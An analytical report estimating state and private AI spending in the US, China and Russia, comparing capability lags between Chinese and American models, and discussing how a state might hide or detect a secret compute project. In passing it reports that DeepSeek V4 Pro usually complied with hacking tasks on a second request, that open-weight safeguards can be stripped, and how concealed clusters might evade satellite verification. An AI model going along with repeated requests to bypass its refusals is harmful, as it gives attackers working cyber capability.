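Much of China's public money for AI goes into investments rather than purchases. The third national chip fund registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion) in 2024, and a national AI fund followed in early 2025 with about 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). Together they total more than $55 billion, but the chip fund is one of the AI fund's backers, so that total counts some money twice. Large state banks supplied about a third of the chip fund, so adding state-bank finance as a separate item would also risk double counting. Registered capital is money that investors have promised to pay in over several years. The chip fund also supports factories whose products go into phones and cars.

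Local "guidance funds" are even harder to track. Governments set up these investment funds to earn a return while steering money towards official priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that they put $912 billion into companies between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion into AI companies. Many of the funds invest in other funds, so adding up their reported investments can count the same money twice. If a provincial fund puts 1 billion yuan into a city fund, which then invests it in a start-up, the two funds report 2 billion yuan of investment but the start-up receives only 1 billion. Counting only what companies receive avoids this error, but it doesn't show how much of the money went into AI, because a firm classified as an AI company may also make cameras or run a delivery service.

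Announced fund sizes are less informative than either figure. In March 2025 China announced a $138 billion state venture-capital fund for AI and other advanced technologies, but officials hoped to raise that sum over about twenty years, partly from local governments and private investors.

With a bank loan, the state's real contribution is the discount on the interest. Suppose that a state bank lends a chipmaker 10 billion yuan at 2 percent when a commercial bank would charge 4 percent. The subsidy is 200 million yuan a year, so an analyst who counts the whole loan as state spending in its first year overstates it fiftyfold. (If the borrower never repays, the analyst who counted only the interest will turn out to have been too low.)

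Subsidies in the form of tax breaks or cheap electricity may leave no payment to find. A data centre that draws 100 MW all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so a discount of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour would be worth about $26 million a year. That sum would probably appear only as lower revenue for a utility or a local government. If an analyst has already counted everything the data centre's owner spends, adding a tax credit that paid for part of it would count the same money twice.

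### State-owned firms and classified totals

A state-owned company can spend more than the ministry responsible for the same field. Ukraina.ru reports that Sber, Russia's largest bank, has announced a $5.5 billion programme for AI infrastructure, over seven times the size of the federal AI project. The Russian state owns a majority of Sber and can direct it, so the programme plausibly counts as state investment. But Sber also sells AI services for profit, and some of the programme would be ordinary business spending under any owner.

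The programme wouldn't appear in the federal budget, so the figure would have to be checked against Sber's own accounts and filings. Ukraina.ru cites none of these and doesn't say how many years the money covers, so the $5.5 billion remains an unverified claim. Adding it to the 146 billion roubles from 2024 would risk another double count, because Sber could be one of the outside investors in the programme behind that figure.

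The last item is classified spending, for which usually only a total is available. The US government publishes the size of its intelligence budget, which was more than $100 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, but not how much of it went to AI. One percent of that budget would be over $1 billion, more than all the AI contracts and agreements that Stanford HAI found for that year. The total is therefore too high an upper limit to narrow the estimate of AI spending much.

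China and Russia publish less about their defence budgets than the United States does, and a defence ministry's budget may not cover all of a country's military spending. *Russian Military Budget Expenditures*, on the reference site GlobalSecurity.org, notes that Russia assigns some military spending to other ministries and agencies. An analyst can't solve that problem by reading the published budget more carefully.

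### How the CIA priced the Soviet military

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) faced the same difficulty during the Cold War, when the Soviet Union published a defence budget that nobody believed. It responded with a "building-block" estimate. Analysts used satellite photographs and other intelligence to count Soviet missiles, aircraft, ships, soldiers and other forces. They then estimated a price for each item, multiplied it by the quantity, and added up the results.

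The CIA estimated Soviet defence spending in both dollars and roubles. The dollar estimate showed what the Soviet programme would have cost the United States, and therefore how large it was by American standards. The rouble estimate, which attempted to reconstruct Soviet prices, showed how heavily defence weighed on the Soviet economy. A 1977 CIA paper warned that dollar costs "do not measure actual Soviet expenditures for defense".

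No single exchange rate could convert between the rouble and dollar estimates of Soviet defence spending. The CIA's *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967) estimated that the missile-defence system around Moscow cost 100 million roubles that year, or $165 million, and that interceptor aircraft cost 300 million roubles, or $720 million. The implied rate was $1.65 per rouble for missile defence and $2.40 for aircraft.

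Dollar estimates also tend to exaggerate a country's spending when it uses a lot of something that is cheap there. The Soviet Union had large numbers of poorly paid conscripts, and costing them at American wages made its military look very expensive. The CIA's *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities 1966-76* put Soviet activities in 1976 at about $120 billion, a third more than the United States spent. The figure was a useful measure of the size of those activities, but the Soviet government hadn't spent the equivalent of $120 billion.

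The CIA's most embarrassing error was in its rouble prices. It had estimated that defence took 6 to 8 percent of Soviet gross national product, the value of everything the economy produced. In 1976, after new evidence about Soviet prices, it raised the estimate to 11 to 13 percent. Its count of weapons had changed little, so the revision didn't imply a stronger Soviet military. The Soviet Union had been paying far more for each weapon than the CIA had thought, which meant that its arms industry was less efficient and its economy under more strain.

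Some critics doubted that prices explained the whole error. The CIA had told Congress that weapons and construction took about 20 percent of Soviet defence spending in 1972, but after the revision it put their share at about 40 percent. Since the total had also doubled, the estimated cost of these items had risen fourfold, and the critics suspected that the CIA had also miscounted some of them.

An estimate of Chinese or Russian AI spending can go wrong in the same way. Ukraina.ru reports that an Nvidia H100 costs $35,000 to $40,000 in the United States and Europe, but one and a half to two times as much in Russia, where it arrives through intermediaries in countries such as Turkey and Kazakhstan. If the federal AI project spent its entire $750 million on these chips over six years, with nothing for buildings, electricity or staff, it could buy about 20,000 at the Western price but only 9,000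 to 14,000 at the Russian price. The chips bought at the Russian price would provide about 1 percent of the computing power at Colossus 2.

Salaries create the opposite error, because Chinese and Russian engineers generally earn less than American ones, and converting their pay at the market exchange rate understates how much work it buys. Analysts should therefore price chips and labour separately. They should use local prices to judge the burden on a state, and common prices to compare the size of programmes.

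The method needs reliable counts as well as prices, and the CIA had far more information than most outside analysts have. *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget* (Beaver, 2024) argues that the US government should publish its defence estimates to inform public debate. The paper comes from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank with a stake in that debate, but publishing the estimates would let outsiders test the prices, which were the weak point in 1976.

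### Public and private money in the three states

Published figures for public spending are easiest to compare by year. American agencies obligated about $5.9 billion for AI in 2024, some 47 times the annual average of about $125 million for Russia's federal AI project. China has no equivalent total. Its guidance funds invested $184 billion from 2000 to 2023, which averaged $7.7 billion a year, more than the American figure. But the Chinese state hoped to recover that money, whereas most of the American money was grants.

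The gap in private investment is much wider. According to Stanford HAI, private investment in 2025 came to $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The figures come from the data company Quid and cover private financing, such as venture capital, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. A few huge deals have a large effect on the totals. OpenAI's $40 billion round alone would be 14 percent of the American total.

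The comparison leaves out China's guidance funds, as Stanford HAI acknowledges. If the funds kept investing in AI companies at their long-run average of $7.7 billion a year, China's total for 2025 would rise to about $20 billion and the ratio would fall to 14 to 1. If they had made nearly all their investments in the last ten years of the period, their annual average would be $18 billion and the ratio 9 to 1. Both adjustments may overcorrect, because Quid's data may already include private rounds in which a guidance fund took part.

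A longer period narrows the gap more. From 2013 to 2025, private investors put $757.3 billion into American AI companies and $131.8 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of less than 6 to 1. Adding the whole $184 billion to the Chinese side lowers the ratio to about 2.4 to 1, although the periods don't match exactly. The ratio of 23 to 1 reflects an extraordinary year for American fundraising and is a bad estimate of how much more the United States has invested in AI overall.

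Private investment figures also omit what companies in the United States and China spend on AI out of their own profits. The omission appears large in China, whose roughly two million H100-equivalents would have cost $35 billion even at half the Western price of an H100. Private investors put only $1.5 billion into Chinese generative AI companies in 2025. (Generative AI produces text, images and the like, and includes most frontier models.) China bought the chips over several years, but the gap is so large that established technology companies and the state must have paid for most of them.

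Adding capital spending on data centres to private investment would be the wrong way to fix the omission, because it would count the same dollars twice. Much of the money AI developers raise goes to cloud companies as rent and then into data centres.

### A low, a middle and a high estimate

Estimates of the PLA's annual spending on AI-related equipment depend heavily on their assumptions. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, a study of Chinese military purchases in 2020, found that 343 of 18,354 public equipment contracts, or 1.9 percent, concerned AI or autonomy. The PLA spent about 41 percent of its official budget, or $86 billion, on equipment. If AI's share of that spending matched its share of the contracts, it came to about $1.6 billion.

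CSET presents the $1.6 billion as a floor, since the most expensive AI projects are probably classified. But the figure is based on AI's share of contracts, not its share of spending. The 205 AI contracts with a stated value averaged $240,000 and totaled only about $49 million. If the PLA's other contracts were larger on average, as they would be if they included ships and aircraft, AI's share of spending would be below 1.9 percent.

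The table applies this approach to 2024, when China's official defence budget was about $230 billion, and uses the newer count of contract awards for the low value.

| Estimate | Assumptions | Annual spending |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Only the publicly announced AI contracts of 2023 and 2024 exist; those without a stated value match the average of the rest | $0.4 billion |
| Middle | Equipment takes 41 percent of the official budget, and AI 1.9 percent of that | $1.8 billion |
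| High | The true budget is 1.5 times the official one; equipment takes 41 percent, and AI 5 percent of that | $7.1 billion |

The 5 percent comes from *Harnessed Lightning*, which found that about one in twenty public equipment contracts from the PLA's five main service branches concerned AI. The 1.5 multiplier is an assumption about spending outside the official budget. The low value is almost certainly an underestimate, because a quarter of the 66,207 procurement notices in the 2020 data were classified as confidential or secret.

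The middle value is the most reasonable single guess, but the high value is about eighteen times the low one. Even the high value is slightly less than the $7.2 billion that US agencies obligated under AI contracts in 2026. This is weak evidence that the Pentagon spends more, because the years and definitions differ and both countries have classified programmes.

All three estimates use market exchange rates, so they also understate what the money buys in China. If labour made up half of the middle estimate, and Chinese engineers cost half as much as American ones, the same work would cost $2.7 billion in the United States.

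## Comparing the models, and tracing where each country's capability came from

Chips and money limit the AI a country can build, but its actual capability has to be judged from its models. Anyone can test a published model, so this part of the assessment rests on firmer evidence than the spending estimates do. Even so, estimates in 2026 of how far Chinese or open-weight models trail the frontier ranged from about three to nine months, largely because the testers were measuring different things.

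### How testers score a model

A model's benchmark score is usually the share of tasks it solves, so the score means little without the name of the test. The ranking site Arena instead asks visitors to compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. These votes measure what people like and only partly what the models can do.

A single test covers few skills, so analysts also merge many tests into one index. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body for AI, does this with item response theory, a method from psychometrics for comparing students who sit exams. CAISI (2026) gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

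p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the actual results. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also puts results from many benchmarks on one scale.

Governments also run their own tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* was AISI's first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private.

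### Turning a score gap into a lag

Capability lag is the time by which one country's best model trails the date on which another country's model reached the same level. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, scored 157.3 on the ECI in Epoch AI's data of 1 September. The top American model in the same data, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so

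lag = score gap ÷ points per year = 5.2 ÷ 14 = 0.37 years

or a little over four months. (At 15 points a year, a gap of 5 points would be exactly four months.)

This calculation assumes that the frontier rises smoothly, but it jumps whenever a developer releases a better model. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that an analyst can match the trailing model to the next frontier model above it, the next one below it, or a trend line. Kimi K3's lag is 4.4 months when matched to the next model above (GPT-5.4 Pro), 5.3 months when matched to the next one below (GPT-5.3 Codex), and 5.1 months when matched to the trend line. The trend line is probably the best choice because it depends least on any single release date.

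Measurement error affects the estimated lag more than the choice of method does. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The lag behind American models is seven months if the true score is at the bottom of that range and less than three months if it is at the top.

Some comparisons use percentages instead of months. Stanford HAI put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. These small percentages can describe the same gap as a lag of several months. Kimi K3's ECI score, for example, is 3.2 percent below Claude Fable 5's.

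A percentage gap also depends on where the scale starts. Epoch AI set its scale arbitrarily, fixing GPT-5 at 150 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. If it had chosen 50 and 30 instead, every gap in points would be the same, but Kimi K3 would be 8 percent behind. A percentage gap is therefore informative only if one also knows how quickly scores on that scale rise.

The gap also depends on the date of the comparison, because China's lag shrinks when a Chinese developer releases a strong model and grows again with each American release. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after Kimi K3 came out. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis's index but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

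### Reconciling the published lags

The main measurements are below. The newest comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which summarises the organisation's work on the subject.

| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American models, many skills | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, many skills | 4 months on average |
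| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, five fields | 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure is the lowest, partly because Epoch AI used a lenient rule. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent frontier model that was not clearly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of them. When Epoch AI required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. At a rate of 14 points a year, the average gap of 8 points also implies a lag of nearly seven months, the same as in the direct comparison of the two countries.

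The open-weight lag is only a proxy for China's lag. Some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, are closed, and OpenAI and Google have published the weights of some American models. The proxy worked well in late April 2026, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was both the best open-weight model and the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's data. It would stop working if Chinese developers kept their best models private.

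Epoch AI's index gives almost the same lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro as CAISI's estimate of eight months. The model scored 149.2 on the index in April 2026, a level that the American frontier first reached with GPT-5 about eight and a half months earlier. Critics have doubted CAISI's estimate. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* argues that the agency "likely has its own political agenda", and points out that Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap while CAISI's chart shows a widening one. The suspicion is reasonable, since CAISI's parent department also writes the export controls, but Epoch AI's similar result supports the eight-month figure.

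The choice of model explains more of the difference. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored slightly higher on the ECI, trailing the frontier by about five months. The two scores are close enough that their order could be wrong. Even so, testing one model measures only that model's lag, and the country's lag may be shorter.

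Whether the gap is widening depends partly on whether it is measured in months or points. Before developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, the frontier rose by only about 6 points a year. If China had stayed seven months behind throughout, its gap would have grown from 3.5 points then to about 8 now.

The lag for a single model also varies with the test. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that it matched an American model released 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis index. It was four months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks and nearly seven on a longer simulated attack. Epoch AI's scores also imply a lag of about seven months. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but that it lagged behind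 the American frontier.

China's position seems to have worsened by late November, although Artificial Analysis had changed its method since June, so the gaps on its index in the two months aren't comparable. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the top American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the index, while the top Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. In June the best Chinese open-weight model had been 9 points behind. The clearest sign that the method change affected scores is that GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, more than the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro did in November.

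Tom's Hardware also suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, but this forecast depends on whether American developers can stop distillation. For public models in late 2026, a lag of four to eight months fits the measurements best, with the upper half of that range more likely for hacking.

### Level on one test, far behind on another

CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show how much the gap varies by subject:

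| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering, public tasks | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench | Software engineering, non-public tasks | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning, mostly non-public tasks | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 32% |

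The gap between two models' scores varies from test to test partly because it depends on how hard the tasks are. CAISI's index puts GPT-5.5 460 points above V4 Pro, and every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times higher. On an easy task that GPT-5.5 solves 99 percent of the time, V4 Pro would succeed 89 percent of the time, a gap of 10 percentage points. On a harder task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed only 7 percent of the time, a gap of 43 points. Near-equal scores in mathematics may therefore only mean that the tests have become too easy to separate the models.

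Developers can also train for public tests, deliberately or because the questions ended up in their data. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI included tests that DeepSeek couldn't have prepared for, and found a lag of eight months. The two software tests in the table fit this explanation, because the gap is 7 points on public tasks and 34 on non-public ones. However, the two tests also measure somewhat different skills.

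CAISI sensibly guarded against bias by choosing its tests before seeing the results and by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. But it weighted the five fields equally, and hacking and abstract reasoning have only one test each, so two tests on which V4 Pro did badly carry two-fifths of the weight. An index with more mathematics and less hacking would have shown a shorter lag.

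The models still differ in skill after these corrections. Kimi K3 beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's test of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), as Axios reported. CAISI and AISI then jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real vulnerabilities from the Chrome browser to measure how far a model gets towards a working attack. It did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and failed at the hardest levels, according to The Decoder. On these tests, the two countries are roughly level in web design, but China is well behind in developing cyberattacks.

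Long tasks can reveal weaknesses that short tasks miss. In one AISI simulation, the model has to complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then. On this test, DeepSeek therefore lags the frontier by more than AISI's headline range of four to seven months. However, AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer simulations.

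### Models that outsiders can't test

Every lag in this section is measured between public models, but Epoch AI warns that the leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. For example, Epoch's May 2026 data lists Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" as unreleased and gives no score for it.

The true lag between two countries' laboratories is the published lag plus the time the leader keeps its best model private, minus the time the follower does. Suppose the published lag is five months, an American developer waits three months before releasing its best model, and a Chinese developer waits one. The true lag is then seven months. If the waiting times were reversed, it would be three months.

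Chinese developers of open-weight models have commercial reasons to publish quickly, so the published figures more likely understate the American lead than overstate it, though nobody outside the companies knows by how much. These comparisons would also omit any model that a developer built only for its government.

### Russia and other countries

Russia's best-known model developers are Sber and the search and technology company Yandex. Neither appears in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, which covers well over a hundred models, so Sber's GigaChat and Yandex's models cannot be placed on the same scale as American and Chinese ones. Sber claimed near-parity with Chinese models in November 2026, but it sells GigaChat and so is not a neutral source.

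The claim is also vague, because Chinese models released in June and July 2026 ranged from 147.8 points for MiniMax-M3 to 157.3 for Kimi K3, a gap of about eight months of frontier progress. Matching MiniMax-M3 would leave Russia about a year behind the United States. Even a good score on an independent test wouldn't prove that a Russian company could train such a model from scratch, because any company can adapt a Chinese open-weight model.

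France has the strongest record outside the United States and China. Mistral AI's Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 142.5 in April 2026, about 16 months after an American model reached that level. The United Arab Emirates published open weights early, but its newest model in the data, Falcon 2 11B, dates from May 2024. Britain is home to Google DeepMind, which Epoch AI counts as American because of its owner. The data include no South Korean or Indian models, though both countries may have some, since Epoch AI scores only models with results on enough public benchmarks.

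### Why the capability gap is smaller than the compute gap

The United States has five to seven times as much AI compute as China, so it is surprising that China lags by only a few months. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) also treats it as puzzling that American companies have not pulled away despite such a large lead in resources.

Estimates of training compute make the puzzle harder to explain. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Grok 4, released half a year earlier, used about 86 times as much and scored slightly lower. Epoch AI labels its Grok 4 figure speculative, and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently. GPT-5, a fairer comparison, used about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored less than 2 points higher.

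Some of the saving comes from good engineering in China. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for instance, has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them at a time, which greatly reduces the number of operations. A follower also has an easier job than a leader, because it knows a result is possible and can often learn how others achieved it. Capability passes between countries through open weights, distillation, stolen weights, espionage and the movement of researchers, each of which gives the receiver something different.

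### Open weights

A country that downloads an open-weight model gets a finished product almost free. It can also remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. AISI found that the safeguards on the Chinese models it tested were already weak. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, but it usually complied when the testers asked again.

Running such a model takes far less hardware than training one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 chips could hold the model, although serving many users would take far more.

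Capability that spreads this way can be dangerous. Mozilla had published security fixes for the Firefox browser but not yet shipped them to users when Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn them into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

A country that downloads a foreign model still lacks most of what it would need to build a successor. If the foreign developer stops publishing, the downloaded model keeps working but falls behind the frontier by about 14 points a year. The United States also gains capability from Chinese open-weight models. The Decoder notes that Cursor, an American company, built its own coding model on a Chinese one.

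### Distillation, and the accusations of 2026

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to imitate the rest. The answers are most useful when they include the reasoning steps as well as the result.

This can be very cheap. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) would cost about $9,000 at OpenAI's price for GPT-5.4 mini, a small model. The same answers from a frontier model would cost several times more, but still a tiny fraction of the cost of a large training run.

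The receiver gains the skills that developers teach in the second stage of training. That stage has become much more important. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the stage's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute rose from about 5 percent in early 2024 to a projected 55 percent by late 2026.

Distillation doesn't provide the base model, which the developer must train or download. It also transfers only the skills that the questions draw out, and it is a poor way to overtake the model being copied. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. This could be so if American models refuse many hacking requests and so leave few good answers to copy, but a lack of training in hacking would produce the same result.

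On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation of advanced American models, according to The Korea Times. The accusation supported Kratsios's earlier memo about "industrial-scale" theft. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress came from distillation, which is narrower than denying that they ever used it.

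The best evidence of distillation would be account records showing many linked users sending systematic questions to a model. The American companies hold those records and outsiders can't inspect them, so claims about the extent of the distillation remain unverified.

Test results offer some indirect evidence of imitation. A model that imitates others might do well on familiar public tests and badly on new ones, and CAISI found this pattern in DeepSeek V4 Pro. But a model simply trained hard for public tests would show the same pattern.

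A better test began in the autumn, when American developers made copying harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and developers increasingly hide their models' full reasoning from users. If Chinese progress depended heavily on distillation, it should now slow. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with the new obstacles. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases too, but reports attribute that delay to American rules on rented chips, which Washington tightened at about the same time. Nobody can yet say how much of any slowdown is due to each cause.

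### Stolen weights and espionage

A state that stole the weights of a closed model would gain everything an open-weight release offers, but with a frontier model and in secret. A terabyte of weights would fit on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it in a little over two hours. The state would have the model without the safeguards the developer runs alongside it, and could train it further.

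The thief would still need chips to run the model, and perhaps software the developer wrote for its own machines. It wouldn't have the training data or the team to build the next version. A stolen model would go out of date as quickly as a downloaded one, so a state that relied on theft would have to keep stealing. The September accusation concerned distillation, not stolen weights. But a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep it off public leaderboards, so the theft wouldn't show up in the published lags.

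Espionage against a laboratory can also yield knowledge rather than a model: how to prepare the data, which settings keep a large training run stable, and which expensive ideas failed. This knowledge would most help a country that already has skilled engineers and plenty of chips, because the engineers could use it to avoid wasted runs. A country without those engineers and chips would gain little from it. Methods also become outdated, and at the frontier's recent pace, a method stolen six months after its use comes from a model about 7 points behind the frontier.

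### Researchers who move

Researchers have knowledge that isn't written down, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running. Some prominent researchers have returned to China from the United States, including Yang Zhilin, the chief executive of Moonshot AI, and Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist at Tencent.

Researchers who leave American institutions aren't typical. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked on AI at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, according to Qian. People of Chinese origin made up 35.7 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. Migration has therefore helped the United States more than China, at least in numbers. The figures don't measure how much expertise the few who left took with them, and a single experienced leader may matter more to a start-up than dozens of junior staff.

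Researchers who return to China don't bring chips, money or their former employers' computer systems with them. Qian reports that Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of what American ones do, and that their shortage of compute leaves researchers less free to try new ideas. The compute shortage thus makes it harder to recruit the people who could help China do more with the chips it has.

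## Looking for a programme that a state wants to hide

Companies that hold back a model still build their data centres in public view. A government could try to conceal the whole project, including the chips, the building and the staff. It probably could not hide a new frontier-size data centre for long from a rival with good satellites and spies. A smaller project would be much easier to hide, as would one that secretly used chips in a known data centre.

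### What a secret project would need

The project's visibility depends mostly on its size. By the training formula, 100,000 H100-equivalents could match Grok 4's training run in about 145 days. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that a cluster of that size would draw about 150 megawatts (MW). Scher and Thiergart (2025) put it at about 130 MW in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Either figure is roughly half the capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus.

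A cluster of 10,000 chips would need about four years to match Grok 4, but only about six months to match GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It came out in August 2025, so a state that repeated its training now would be more than a year behind the frontier. Better training methods would make up part of the difference. The formula leaves out experiments, failed runs and the chips needed to run the finished model. A small secret project is therefore better suited to following the leaders than overtaking them.

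At the other extreme, Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that an all-out national effort might gather 27 million H100-equivalents. These would draw 7.4 gigawatts, which is nearly eight times the power of Colossus 2 and too much for any government to hide.

Each thing the project needs leaves a trace, and masking the trace has a cost:

| Need | Trace | How a state could mask it | Cost of masking it |
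|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales, customs and company records | Smuggling, front companies, or chips taken from a civilian cloud | Higher prices, or worse service for civilian customers |
| Power | Grid connections, substations, generators | Its own power plant | A second large facility to build and conceal |
| Cooling | Cooling towers, chillers, waste heat | Underground halls, a factory as cover, seawater | Slower construction and harder maintenance |
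| Construction | Digging, cranes, lorries | A military base or an existing industrial site | Little money, but foreign spies already watch bases |
| Researchers | Papers that stop, unexplained job moves | Recruits from companies that publish little anyway | A smaller pool of talent, and more people who could talk |
| Network | Fibre links, heavy traffic between sites | Training in a single building | A larger and more visible building |

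Chips are the hardest of these to do without. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives this as a main reason for checking compute rather than data or algorithms, which can be copied while leaving little evidence.

### Where a state could hide it

An underground hall hides the servers, but the operator still has to get rid of their heat. Satellites can also see the excavation, although Scher and Thiergart warn that methods for detecting underground sites may not distinguish a data centre from other digging. They also note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts. One such reactor could power 100,000 H100s without a grid connection, but the state would also have to cool the reactor, guard it and explain why it was there.

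Satellites can photograph a military base that journalists and inspectors can't enter, and a row of industrial chillers suddenly appearing there would interest a foreign analyst more than the same equipment in a business park.

The main difficulty with hiding an AI cluster under the sea would be repairing it. Teague and colleagues find that power and cooling would be manageable, because undersea cables already carry far larger loads and cold water is plentiful. But when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to cluster size, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have one every half hour. Many repairs require someone to unplug or clean a part by hand, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule on the seabed.

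Building the underwater site would also be conspicuous. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines and so have shipyards suited to making the hulls. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely build underground or disguise a site on land.

A state could also split training across many small sites. Rahman (2026) estimates in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that this roughly triples the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, and that a run ten times larger would require more than a hundred times the hardware spending.

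The cheapest option is probably to take over chips in a known data centre, which requires no new building, power line or purchase. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A tenth of China's roughly two million H100-equivalents could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about ten weeks, if the state could link them well enough. But civilian customers would lose that capacity in a country already short of chips, and some of the cloud company's engineers would have to know why.

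### What a search from outside can find

Satellites are the best tool a rival can use without permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A 10 MW data centre can fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers, which few buildings that small have. The cooling equipment of a 1 MW data centre looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a 100 kW data centre fits in a shipping container.

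The 10 MW threshold is based mainly on one study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed four below it. The threshold doesn't account for owners who try to hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten say that searchers can't rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although those at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A cluster big enough for a training run like Grok 4's is therefore about the largest that might escape notice.

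Finding a large data centre doesn't establish that it is used for AI. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) released a thermal satellite image, sharp enough to show details 3.5 metres across, of cooling equipment running at a large data centre in Texas that belongs to a bitcoin miner. The image supports SatVu's claim that it can see whether a site is operating, but it doesn't show whether the site runs bitcoin machines or AI chips, since both turn their electricity into heat. Power records have the same limitation, because cryptocurrency mines can also use a lot of electricity. The US government has counted 137 of them in the country, some drawing up to 500 MW.

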